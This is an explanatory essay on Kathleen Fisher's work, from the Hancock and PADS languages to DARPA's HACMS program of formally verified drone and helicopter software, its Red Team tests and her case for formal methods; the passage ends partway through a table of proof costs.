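# Kathleen Fisher, the HACMS Program and the Case for Formal Methods

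## Fisher's background and what formal methods are

Kathleen Fisher is an American computer scientist who specialises in programming languages. She created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS, pronounced "hack 'ems"), a program at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its researchers rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles using mathematical proofs, and professional hackers then tried to break in. Computer scientists had disagreed for decades over whether proofs could protect software large enough to be useful. HACMS gave both sides a test result to debate, and Fisher has pressed for wider use of proofs ever since.

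She came to the field more or less by accident. In the Computing Research Association's *Interview with Kathleen Fisher*, she recalls taking a first course at Stanford because she was embarrassed to have a powerful computer in her room that she could not use. The next course introduced her to the halting problem, the result that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. She liked that such a short proof could show something so useful to be impossible. The same result rules out any automatic tool that could settle every question about every program, which is one reason the methods she later championed still need people.

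Fisher received her PhD from Stanford in 1996 under John Mitchell, with a thesis on type systems for object-oriented languages. A type system is a set of rules for accepting or rejecting a program before it runs. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, applies these rules. Object-oriented programs send requests, called messages, to objects, and they fail when an object receives a message it has no code to handle. In *A Lambda Calculus of Objects and Method Specialization* (1994), Fisher, Honsell and Mitchell devised a type system that catches this "message not understood" error before the program runs.

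Fisher (2025) told an audience in *Managing my life, my career, and the little bumps along the way* that the academic job market was poor when she graduated, so she joined AT&T Labs, the telephone company's research arm. She stayed until 2011, spent three years as a program manager at DARPA, and in 2014 became a professor at Tufts University, where she chaired the computer science department from 2016 to 2021. She later directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office and worked at the policy institute RAND, and she has run Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) since February 2026.

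### What a proof establishes

Formal methods are mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying, building and checking software or hardware, usually with proofs that a computer can verify. Fisher describes them in Hertz Foundation's *Faces of the Foundation* (2018) as "a machine-checked way to make sure you're not making certain mistakes". A proof rules out only certain mistakes because it always concerns some stated property. The specification is the statement of what a system must and must not do, and the proof is a chain of logical steps from the program's text to the specification.

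For example, a function might read a message into a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes. The first byte of the message gives its length, n, which can be from 0 to 255.

```
n = first byte of the message
if n > 64, reject the message and stop
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = next byte of the message
    i = i + 1
```

If the programmer forgot the second line, tests with messages of 5, 20 and 64 bytes would all still pass. But a message with n = 200 would write 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. An attacker who chooses those bytes well can sometimes make the machine run them as instructions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage exploited this flaw in a car's CD player. They doctored a song so that it played normally on a PC but overflowed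 a buffer in the player, which let them run their own code.

Even with the check in place, testing covers only the messages somebody tries. A 64-byte message alone has 256 to the power 64 possible contents, a number with 155 digits. A tester may reasonably guess that only the length matters and try all 256 lengths, but that guess is already an argument about the code, and a proof can make such an argument checkable.

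The short proof relies on the fact that i lies between 0 and n at the start of every round of the loop. This is true on entry, when i is 0, and each round keeps it true because the body runs only when i < n and then adds 1. The check ensures that n ≤ 64, so at each write 0 ≤ i < n ≤ 64, and i is one of the buffer's positions, 0 to 63. The argument covers every message, including those no tester would think of.

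The proof above also covers less than it seems to. A function that rejected every message would satisfy the same specification. Ruling that out requires a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the program does exactly what its specification requires on every input. Here, if n ≤ 64, the buffer must end up holding the n bytes of the message in order, and otherwise the function must report an error and leave the buffer unchanged. The proof also covers only writes, so if a sender announces 60 bytes and supplies 3, the loop can still read past the end of the message into other memory. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL cryptographic library, was a missing check of that kind, and attackers could use it to extract secret keys. Full memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, needs a second condition, that at least n bytes have arrived.

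The proof also assumes that the buffer is 64 bytes long, that no other part of the program changes n between the check and the loop, that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Fisher and colleagues give the general warning in italics: "the results only apply if the assumptions are satisfied".

In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-languages researcher, reported 325 bugs in C compilers that he found by feeding them randomly generated programs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler that came with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct. About six years of processor time spent testing the verified middle of the compiler turned up none of the errors that Regehr had found in every other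 compiler he tested. These results are good evidence for the proof within the parts it covered, and they show that the place to look for bugs in any verified system is in the parts its proof assumes are correct.

Specifications can also be wrong. SRI International (2025), a research institute with its own formal methods program, calls specification the field's "Achilles' heel" because real specifications are often ambiguous or inconsistent and keep changing. How hard they are to write depends on the software. Fisher and colleagues write that one sentence can define a correct compiler: the translated program must behave as the original permits. They say no such sentence exists for the core of an operating system.

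### The range of tools

Few programs get a proof of functional correctness, and most do not need one. Fisher and colleagues place the available tools on an illustrative chart, in which the effort a tool requires rises with the strength of its guarantee.

Type systems are among the easiest formal methods. They work on as much code as people can write, but they rule out only simple mistakes, such as passing a date to a function that takes a message. An ordinary type checker would not detect the missing length check.

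Several kinds of tool fall between these extremes and do most of their work automatically. A model checker explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. This is easy for the buffer function, since n and i can form at most 65,536 pairs, but the number of states grows very quickly when parts of a program run side by side. A static analyser examines code without running it, and is called sound if it misses no error of the kind it looks for, though it may raise false alarms. Facebook's Infer, which the 2017 paper classes as a sound static analyser, took four hours to analyse the company's whole Android and iOS code base and under ten minutes to check a single change. It established only that programs would not follow empty pointers or leak resources. Automatic theorem provers search for a proof of a stated formula. Verified runtime monitors watch a program while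 it runs and step in when it breaks a rule.

Interactive proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL and Coq (now called Rocq) are at the far end of the spectrum of formal methods. A person writes the proof, and the machine checks each step. These tools can establish full functional correctness, but in 2017 they required PhD-level expertise and could handle programs of only roughly 100,000 lines. A modern car or desktop operating system has far more code than that, so anyone who uses proofs for security has to choose which code to verify.

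### Languages for telephone data

AT&T hired Fisher as a theorist. In *Dr. Kathleen Fisher*, an interview on the Building Better Systems podcast, she says her employers then wondered why they had one. She looked for something they would find useful and settled on domain-specific languages (DSLs), small programming languages made for one kind of task. She also worked on Moby, an experimental language for concurrent programs, but it was the DSLs that brought her customers.

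The first was Hancock, which she designed with Anne Rogers and others for AT&T's statisticians. They kept a "signature" for each telephone number, a running profile of its calling habits that the company used to detect fraud and to aim its marketing. The arithmetic was simple. In the sample program that Bonachea, Fisher and colleagues (1999), in *Hancock*, print in full, the daily update for call time is

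new profile = 0.15 × today's seconds + 0.85 × old profile.

AT&T carried more than 250 million calls on a weekday, and storing even two bytes per phone number took 500 megabytes. To save space, programmers stored call time as one of sixteen coarse grades. They converted the grades to seconds for calculations and then back again, and they often confused the two forms. In Hancock, the programmer declares once how grades and seconds correspond, and the compiler generates the conversion code. It also generates the loops over sorted call records that programmers had been writing by hand.

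Speaking from memory on the podcast, Fisher says that Hancock let the statisticians keep 120 bytes per customer instead of two, and that it saved AT&T hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 1999 paper is more cautious. It reports short programs and enthusiastic users, but acknowledges that a fair comparison with hand-written code was very hard to make. Singel (2007) took a less favourable view of the application in *AT&T Invents Programming Language for Mass Surveillance*, which described the company using Hancock to work out from its call records who was talking to whom.

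One of the hardest parts of writing a Hancock program was describing the incoming data, and Fisher's next language grew out of that. PADS, for Processing Ad hoc Data Sources, is a language for describing data as they actually arrive, errors included. Fisher and Gruber, in *PADS*, use web-server logs as an example. A server adds one line to its log for each request, like this:

`192.0.2.17 - - [03/Mar/2005:09:15:00 +0000] "GET /a.html HTTP/1.0" 200 30`

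The line gives the client's address, two identity fields (a dash means the server did not record them), the time, the request, a three-digit response code and the number of bytes returned. A PADS description lists these fields in order, with a type for each and the literal spaces, brackets and quotation marks between them. The type for the response code reads:

`Ptypedef Puint16_FW(:3:) response_t : response_t x => { 100 <= x && x < 600};`

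The response code is defined as a whole number of exactly three characters, from 100 to 599. From the full description, the PADS compiler generates a C data structure to hold each record, functions to read and write it, and a "parse descriptor" that records the number, type and location of errors found during reading. If a line has 999 as its response code, the generated parser reads the three digits, finds that the number is out of range, records one error for that field and continues. The analyst's program can then stop, discard the record or repair it. Programmers don't have to write these many checks by hand. For a log of telephone orders, the compiler generated 7,903 lines of C from a 68-line description.

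PADS also generates a program that gathers statistics on the data. The program flagged 6.666 per cent of the byte counts as errors in a log that researchers had used in several studies of web traffic. The servers had sometimes written a dash instead of a number, which the format's documentation did not mention. Running the generated checks on real data had exposed a fault in the specification. *The PADS Project* (Fisher and Walker, 2011) gives a later description of the field, which allows a number or a dash.

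That overview also describes how Fisher and her co-workers built a small mathematical model of data-description languages and proved that, in the model, the error report a parser returns always matches the errors it detected. When they translated PADS into the model, they found several bugs in the existing C version. Stating precisely what PADS should do improved the C version, although the theorem did not guarantee that version was correct.

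Most of the errors in the data PADS handled at AT&T were accidents. Fisher and her colleagues later wrote software that infers a description from sample data. She says on the podcast that it often succeeds when a "semi clueless person" produced the data but is hopeless against an adversary. Network software does face adversaries, and in *Ad Hoc Data*, Fisher (2004) listed "Can this packet cause a buffer overflow?" among the questions people want to ask of internet traffic. DARPA now describes parsers as the "trusted gatekeepers" of high-assurance software and blames parsers hand-written in C for security holes. The 64-byte function above is a small example of such a parser.

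### What she took from AT&T

In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), Fisher says she arrived at AT&T doing research for its own sake and found a laboratory "where impact was everything". She learned there to ask why research mattered as well as whether the science was good, a change she calls transformative for her career. She was recalling this decades later, but the 1999 paper shows the same attitude. Outsiders had criticised how the statisticians stored signatures. The Hancock team investigated and found that the method, despite its flaws, gave the statisticians' clients the fast access to individual records they needed, which the critics had overlooked.

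She also learned how hard it is to get people to change tools. She says on the podcast that Hancock succeeded partly because only a few statisticians had to learn it, while everyone else got the results from a web page. She advises offering programmers a library in a language they already know unless there is a compelling reason to create a new one. One such reason is that a deliberately limited language is easier to reason about, because its programs cannot do most of the things that make ordinary code hard to analyse. Another is that a single description can yield several products, as in PADS.

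Both reasons apply to HACMS. For the program, the company Galois created Ivory, a DSL whose compiler produces memory-safe C, and rewrote much of a quadcopter's flight software in it. Fisher and colleagues list using DSLs to generate code and proofs together among the lessons of verification projects. Galois designed Ivory, and Fisher credits her AT&T years only with a general influence on how she judges research. However, one contributor to PADS, John Launchbury, later co-wrote both the main paper on Ivory and the 2017 account of HACMS.

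## How HACMS was conceived, run and tested

### From hacked cars to a funded program

In 2010 Kohno and Savage, the researchers behind the doctored song, plugged into a car's diagnostic port and replaced the software on every computer in the car. Modern cars have between 30 and 100 of these small computers, which control parts such as the brakes, steering and door locks, and the two men found that all of them could reach one another over the car's internal networks. In 2011 they gained the same control without touching the car, through a repair shop's computer, the hands-free phone link, the cellular connection or the CD player. In principle, an attacker could now reach a whole fleet from another country. In Fox News' *DARPA unveils hack proof drone*, Fisher traced HACMS back to the two men's universities, the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego.

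The attacks showed that vehicles needed better software. Fisher thought proofs could help because other people had already verified two programs.

One was seL4, a microkernel, the part of an operating system that must run with full control of the processor. All other software runs on top of it, with only the access that the kernel allows. Researchers at the Australian laboratory NICTA (later Data61) wrote seL4 in about 10,000 lines of C and proved its functional correctness in Isabelle/HOL. The other was CompCert, the C compiler that Regehr tested. Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA had written it and proved it correct in Coq. With CompCert, other projects did not have to assume that their compiler was correct, and seL4 could keep unverified programs from interfering with verified ones on the same machine.

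To start a program, a DARPA manager makes an hour-long case to the agency's leaders, who sit as its "tech council". Fisher asked them for many millions of dollars. On the Building Better Systems podcast, she recalls that some members thought the idea ridiculous because real systems were far too complicated. She concedes that sceptics outside DARPA also had grounds for doubt, because formal-methods researchers had been promising verified systems for about 50 years and for most of that time had managed only toys. She answered the council by pointing to seL4 and CompCert, whose existence she and her colleagues call crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS.

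### The rules

Work on HACMS began in August 2012. Fisher chose vehicles to represent all machines in which software controls something physical, and she wanted real ones to keep the research concrete.

The threat model, which defines what an attacker knows and can do, gave attackers complete knowledge of each vehicle, including its source code, but no physical access to it. Teams therefore could not rely on secrecy, which DARPA's case study *HACMS* describes as one of the traditional defences of such systems. Fisher concentrated on remote attacks because one person can attack many vehicles at once over a network, while physical attacks on the same scale take far more resources. The program also assumed that the hardware was correct. Fisher acknowledges that hardware has vulnerabilities too, but says "you can only do so much" in one program.

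Fisher paired each open, experimental vehicle with a restricted one. Every researcher could study and modify the experimental vehicle. The restricted vehicle's code was proprietary or subject to export controls, so only people with ties to its maker could see it. Researchers would develop a technique on the open vehicle, and the maker's engineers would then apply it to the restricted one. This also tested whether engineers who had not invented the tools could use them. For the Air Team, the pair was a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird (ULB), a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

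The Red Team of professional penetration testers consisted of Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory; Assured Information Security, a security firm that did most of the break-in attempts; and Oxford University. They attacked the vehicles before any work began, to see whether they were already secure, and again after each of three 18-month phases. They also checked that each vehicle still did its job. Otherwise a team could have secured a drone by making it as useless as the function in the earlier example that rejects every message.

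### Baseline and Phase 1

By February 2013 the Red Team had taken control of all the research vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter while it was flying, cut off its operator and flew it themselves. This did not surprise Fisher and colleagues, since the manufacturer had probably worried more about owners losing contact with their drones than about unauthorized connections. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team compromised the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA.

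Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the Air Team that had to fix this. Galois rewrote the quadcopter's flight software in Ivory, the DSL mentioned earlier. Ivory is embedded in Haskell, a general-purpose language, so programmers can use all of Haskell to assemble an Ivory program. Ivory leaves out the features of C that most often cause memory errors. Arrays have a fixed length, pointers always point to something, and programs cannot do arithmetic on pointers or allocate more memory while they run, so the overflow in the 64-byte example could not happen. A memory-safe program can still steer the wrong way. Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues note in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that Ivory alone does not give high assurance that a program is functionally correct.

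A flight controller runs many tasks at once, such as reading sensors and driving motors. Galois's second language, Tower, lets programmers declare these tasks and the connections between them. As with PADS, the compiler generates more than one product from a single description, in this case both the C code that connects the tasks, and a model of the system's architecture.

Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built a tool called AGREE to check such models. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. AGREE tries to prove that if every component meets its contract, the whole system meets its own. Engineers still have to show separately, possibly by ordinary testing, that each component meets its contract. NICTA supplied eChronos, a small operating system for the flight controller.

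The result was the SMACCMCopter, with about 80,000 lines of what the program called high-assurance code. It had nearly all the functions of the original, though only about 80 per cent of its satellite-guided navigation. The team proved three properties of the system:

- It is memory safe.
- It drops every message that is malformed or that lacks proper authentication.
- Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

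The last property rules out a drone that stays safe by ignoring its operator. It does not cover messages that never arrive, so an attacker can still jam the radio link.

The Air Team handed over the quadcopter after 16 months. The Red Team, which had all the source code and design documents, spent six weeks on it and could not break in wirelessly. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

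### Phase 2: attackers already inside

Few manufacturers will rewrite all the software on an aircraft, so in Phase 2 the Air Team gave the quadcopter a second computer, like the helicopter's, and put unverified software on it. This "mission computer" communicated with the ground station and passed commands to the flight computer. It ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and the other for Linux and a camera application.

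A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a "capability", a token that identifies the resource and its permitted uses. NICTA's researchers had proved that no program can gain authority or change data beyond what the system's access policy allows. They had also proved that a suitably configured kernel stops data from passing between programs without permission, although this proof does not cover leaks through timing.

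These theorems greatly shortened the security argument for the quadcopter. Commands could reach the flight computer only through a component that decrypted and authenticated them. Linux could pass messages to that component but could not touch its memory, where the keys were. If the kernel kept the partitions apart and the one trusted component worked, an attacker who controlled Linux could neither read the keys nor command the aircraft, so the team did not have to show anything about the millions of lines of code in Linux. Klein and colleagues note that the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole system remained an informal argument.

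To test seL4, the researchers gave the Red Team administrator access to the Linux partition, as if an attack had already succeeded. After six weeks the testers had neither broken into the quadcopter or the helicopter remotely nor escaped from the partition. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it flew and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally. This is much stronger evidence for seL4 than the Phase 1 result, because encrypting the radio link does not stop an attacker who is already on board.

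### The cyber-retrofit

Fisher and colleagues call the method they used on the helicopter a "cyber-retrofit". They compare it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations and then reattaching the original parts. John Launchbury, who succeeded Fisher as program manager, coined an earlier name, "seismic security retrofit".

The helicopter's mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux as a single application, so a fault in any part could spread to the rest. Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of the retrofit in steps. Engineers first move the whole application, including Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security, since everything is still in one compartment. They then split the application among several virtual machines and allow only narrow channels between them. Next they rewrite the most critical parts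 to run directly on seL4, without Linux. The camera software can stay unchanged, even with its flaws, because it can do little more than send bad data to a component that checks it.

Boeing's engineers did the work on the helicopter, with some support from the researchers. The helicopter first flew with seL4 in July 2015, 18 months ahead of plan, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

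In Phase 3 the team turned to the helicopter's flight computer and rewrote the outer loops of its control software in Ivory. Because of the computer's hardware, they kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no proof of correctness, and relied on the mission computer to shield the flight computer from the outside world. Both aircraft also gained geofencing, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area. It is meant to limit the damage from any attack or bug that gets past the other defences. The researchers also studied how to apply the tools to other military systems, including small ground robots, shipboard control systems and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system.

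### When the helicopter flew under attack

The best-known event of the program is a helicopter flight during a cyberattack with people on board. ARIA's announcement of Fisher's appointment dates this flight to 2014, which is almost certainly wrong. Klein and colleagues, who helped build the system, date it to February 2017, and the other records support them. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the project page of the seL4 group, the kernel was running on the helicopter's computer in March 2014 but first flew in July 2015. In May 2016, Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* described the final flight test as planned for early 2017. The in-flight attack in Phase 2 targeted the quadcopter.

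Accounts of the flight differ in other ways too. DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls, while Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who was required by aviation rules and did not touch the controls. ARIA describes hackers actively trying to take over, which suggests a live contest, while Cofer and colleagues describe attacks that started from compromised equipment on board. One attack came from a maintenance device, and the other used the camera software to try to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. These attacks went beyond the original threat model because they required earlier physical access to the aircraft or its parts. They disabled some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

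Fisher left DARPA in July 2014, about five months into Phase 2. Launchbury was running HACMS by March 2015, when Engadget's *The Pentagon wants unhackable drone helicopters by 2018* (2015) quoted him as the program's lead, and Raymond Richards managed it after him. Fisher conceived the program, secured its funding, set its rules and oversaw Phase 1. The teams developed the technology, and the Phase 2 security tests and both helicopter flights took place after she left. Klein and colleagues thank all three managers, and Fisher in particular "for having the vision to start the program".

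### The ground vehicles

Much less is public about the ground vehicles. The Air Team had applied as a group, but the ground researchers submitted separate proposals, and Fisher says on the podcast that they never worked especially well as a team. She saw an advantage in being able to pick the best individual technologies and see what each could do.

The program's ground vehicles were at first a robot and a car. By the end they were an army robot and a self-driving heavy equipment transporter, a truck that apparently replaced the car when the program chose a new vehicle for Phase 3. Both ran software based on seL4. HRL, a research laboratory, led the later ground team, whose tools were meant to let non-experts safely combine verified and unverified components.

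### How much the Red Team tests prove

Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the Red Team failed to disrupt the re-engineered aircraft in any test after the baseline. Cofer and colleagues also report no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts. They quote the Red Team's conclusion that the verified components in the final vehicles showed no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation.

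The Red Team's own report, Draper's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), includes that conclusion and calls the advances revolutionary, but also lists remaining problems. One of the aircraft violated its geofence. The testers also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. Draper classes both as weaknesses in the specifications. Fisher and colleagues state that the helicopter's geofencing software was proved functionally correct, and they do not mention a violation on either aircraft. Such a proof would not have prevented a violation if the specification had a gap.

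Communications security was worse, with the Red Team finding a critical vulnerability in the final vehicles for nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications. Draper does not blame the HACMS tools for this, since the program had ruled much of communications security out of scope early and nobody had claimed to prove the cryptography secure. But a real attacker would not be bound by the program's scope, and the finding is hard to reconcile with DARPA's later statement that nobody has yet hacked the system.

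The Red Team had already found a flaw of this sort in the quadcopter's early communication software, which was open to replay attacks. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine command and sends it again later. The copy is well formed and carries valid authentication, so rejecting malformed and unauthenticated messages will not stop it. The system must also check that each message is new. Draper then showed that its formal tools could also find the flaw.

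The tests excluded some attacks by assumption. Cofer and colleagues treat every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even a command to crash, because a military operator may have reason to give it. They accept that there is no simple defence against an attacker who takes over that user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) identifies a related problem in current protocols between drones and ground stations, which do not account for misuse by an adversary or an unskilled pilot.

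Each assessment also lasted only six weeks, whereas a hostile government could spend years on the problem. Quanta Magazine (2016) rightly notes that the testers had more access to the helicopter's network than real attackers could expect, which partly makes up for the short time. More importantly, the case for security rested on the proofs as well as on the testers' failure. Klein and colleagues valued the tests as a way to uncover assumptions and interface problems that the researchers had missed.

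It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary authentication might have stopped the baseline attack. The Air Team also changed the architecture, the programming language and the hardware. The Red Team sat in on design meetings and reported what it found, and Draper credits this collaboration with eliminating many vulnerabilities before the final delivery. HACMS could not separate these causes because it had no comparison quadcopter with the same encryption, partitions and outside advice but with an unverified kernel and carefully written conventional code.

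The comparisons the team staged fall short of this. Cofer and colleagues flew an insecure version of the quadcopter, which attackers took over, and then the verified version, which resisted the same attacks. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a later demonstration that came closer. A quadcopter with conventional software had encrypted communications, but hackers got in through its camera and replaced the keys. Encryption was not enough without isolation, but whether an unverified kernel would have isolated the camera equally well remained untested. DARPA also took the verified quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2021, and Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 group announced that it withstood the attendees' attacks.

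Klein and colleagues agree that the HACMS results rest on modular design, which they call the software engineer's "trusty old friend". They say the proofs add a guarantee that the boundaries between modules hold. The Phase 2 test is the best evidence for that guarantee, because the attackers started on one side of a boundary and had six weeks to find a way across. Fisher told the podcast that the program's biggest contribution was to take "technical risk off the table" by showing that people could build such systems at all, which is a more modest claim than having measured what proofs add.

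## Her argument that formal methods had become practical

Soon after leaving DARPA in 2014, Fisher began to make a public case for formal methods. She presented HACMS to functional programmers that year in *Using formal methods to enable more secure vehicles* (2014). At a security conference the next summer, Fisher (2015), in *Using Formal Methods to Eliminate Exploitable Bugs*, argued that researchers could at last verify software complex enough to be useful. She reused the abstract almost word for word at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium in 2016, at SPLASH and Code Mesh in 2018, and at ETAPS in 2019. The fullest version is the 2017 paper with Launchbury and Richards. She doesn't number the steps of her argument, but they come to this:

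1. Many break-ins exploit errors that programmers made when they wrote the code.
2. Proofs can exclude whole classes of these errors.
3. The obstacles that once confined proofs to toy programs have shrunk.
4. Only a small, critical part of a system needs proof.
5. Therefore people can now make important systems much safer.

### Coding errors and what proofs exclude

Fisher and colleagues support the first step mostly with examples, such as a 2015 flaw in a font library that let attackers run code on every version of Windows that Microsoft then supported. They also cite an IBM report that more than 42 per cent of the roughly 8,000 vulnerabilities reported in 2012 had public exploits, or ready-made attacks. The figure measures how often known flaws become usable, but not how many break-ins start with a coding error rather than, say, a stolen password. They acknowledge that coding errors are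 only one part of security, so their conclusion also depends on the assumption that attackers who can no longer exploit such errors won't easily find another way in.

The best outside check on the second step is the compiler testing that Regehr's team describes in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs that each had only one correct output. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. Most of the bugs they reported were in two widely used open-source compilers, LLVM (202) and GCC (79).

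CompCert, the verified compiler, also failed at first. This was the first function it silently mistranslated:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the two values as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into a very large number. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end.

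Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. When a function needed a lot of memory for its variables, CompCert could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction stores that number in 16 bits, so it can go no lower than −32,768. The model set no limit, on the assumption that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject out-of-range numbers. The assembler did reject them, so these bugs stopped the build rather than producing a faulty program.

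CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and Csmith found no more wrong code in the development version, though it did find other faults. In a comment on Regehr's later post *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer wrote that adding 64-bit integers had left cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. Such failures are a nuisance but don't put hidden flaws in an aircraft's software, and the correctness theorem allows them because it covers only programs that CompCert succeeds in compiling.

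In 2026, the blogger kirancodes described a similar gap in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Testing a verified version of the zlib compression library with random inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the proof assistant and programming language the library runs on. Unverified compilers have still not caught up with CompCert. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer describes spending over $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM.

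### Why the old obstacles had shrunk

Fisher and colleagues give four reasons to try again: faster hardware, more automation, mature tools, and systems too complex for testing alone.

Faster hardware helps because formal tools often search huge numbers of possibilities. But for one central problem, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) found that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as faster hardware. It compared twenty-year-old programs on new computers with new programs on twenty-year-old computers.

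That problem, Boolean satisfiability or SAT, is also the centre of the paper's case for automation. A SAT solver receives a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The 64-byte buffer from earlier shows how this can check a program. Write the message length n and the position i as eight bits each, which makes 16 variables, and ask for values that satisfy

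i < n and n ≤ 64 and i > 63.

No such values exist, so the loop cannot write past the end of the buffer. If the programmer forgets the length check, the condition n ≤ 64 disappears. The solver might then return n = 200 and i = 64, which describe a message that would break the program.

A computer could easily try every combination of values for 16 variables, but each further variable doubles the number of combinations, and 300 variables allow more than 10 to the power 90. Fisher and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that the only known general solution is to try every combination. SAT is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, but solvers don't have to try every combination. They guess some values, work out what follows, and when they reach a contradiction, record a new rule that excludes the guesses responsible. One such rule can eliminate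 a vast number of combinations. Formulas from real problems tend to be much easier than random ones, and according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), modern solvers can handle some with millions of variables.

To show how fast solvers improved, the paper reproduces a graph from Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, who organised the annual SAT competitions. Researchers ran the winning solvers of 2002 to 2011 on the same computer and the same problems, so any gain came from the software. The best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. Fisher and colleagues call this an improvement of two orders of magnitude, or 100-fold, but it is 25-fold, which is still a large gain of about 43 per cent a year for nine years. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes AI agents that have since rewritten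 solvers from the 2024 competition until they beat the 2025 winners.

Faster solvers don't remove all the limits of automation. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes twelve years of work on formal methods, much of it spent trying to make them scale. Many verification tools turn a program into formulas for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to numbers and arrays. These solvers rely on rules of thumb, so renaming a variable can break a proof that used to succeed. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this fragility worsened as the amount of verified code grew, until it delayed deployments. Donaldson eventually switched to fuzzing, or testing with random inputs, because it found real bugs in programs of millions of lines. Fuzzing cannot show that no bugs remain. Fisher and colleagues recommend testing first, to remove the obvious bugs before attempting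 a proof.

The third reason, mature tools, is sound but incomplete. By 2017 many proof assistants and solvers had become productive tools for people other than their inventors. But Donaldson points out that researchers often build tools for small, tidy languages, while real programs use macros, assembly code and odd build systems that take a lot of tedious engineering to support.

In her talks, Fisher named two reasons why proofs had become feasible: specialised logics for reasoning about low-level code, and the decision to develop code and proof together. These are better explanations than the growing complexity of systems, which makes proofs more desirable but no easier to produce. Engineers at Amazon, for example, turned to model checking because their systems had too many states to test and one-in-a-million events happened there every second.

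### What software is worth verifying?

Fisher and colleagues don't expect anyone ever to prove all software correct, but they say it is worth verifying software on which people can build other trustworthy systems. Their candidates are separation kernels, hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine), real-time operating systems, compilers, file systems, web browsers, sandboxes, cryptographic algorithms and garbage collectors (which reclaim unused memory). Researchers had already verified at least one example of each, although most of these examples had limited features.

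HACMS supports this part of the argument well, since the quadcopter's verified kernel confined an attacker to the neighbouring partition even though the attacker controlled everything in it. But the approach requires designers to put everything critical on the verified side of the boundary.

The paper also advises against verifying existing code. Anyone who tries must first work out what the code is supposed to do, often from incomplete documentation. Programmers who know they will need a proof can also choose designs that make the proof easier. This advice fits the cyber-retrofit, which isolated old code without trying to prove it correct.

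Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), succeeded without following this advice. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that was not designed with proofs in mind. Apart from fixing bugs, they changed little of the code. The proof exposed ten bugs, including one in the start-up code. Testing had missed that bug because the developers had tested only on an emulator, which starts in a different mode from the one the processor's specification requires. The advice was sensible when people wrote the proofs, but it now looks more like a judgement about how much work proofs took than a permanent rule.

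### What proofs cost in 2017

Fisher and colleagues reported these costs for proofs that people wrote by hand. The breakdown of CompCert into code and proof comes from Donaldson.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 | 227 cycles, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
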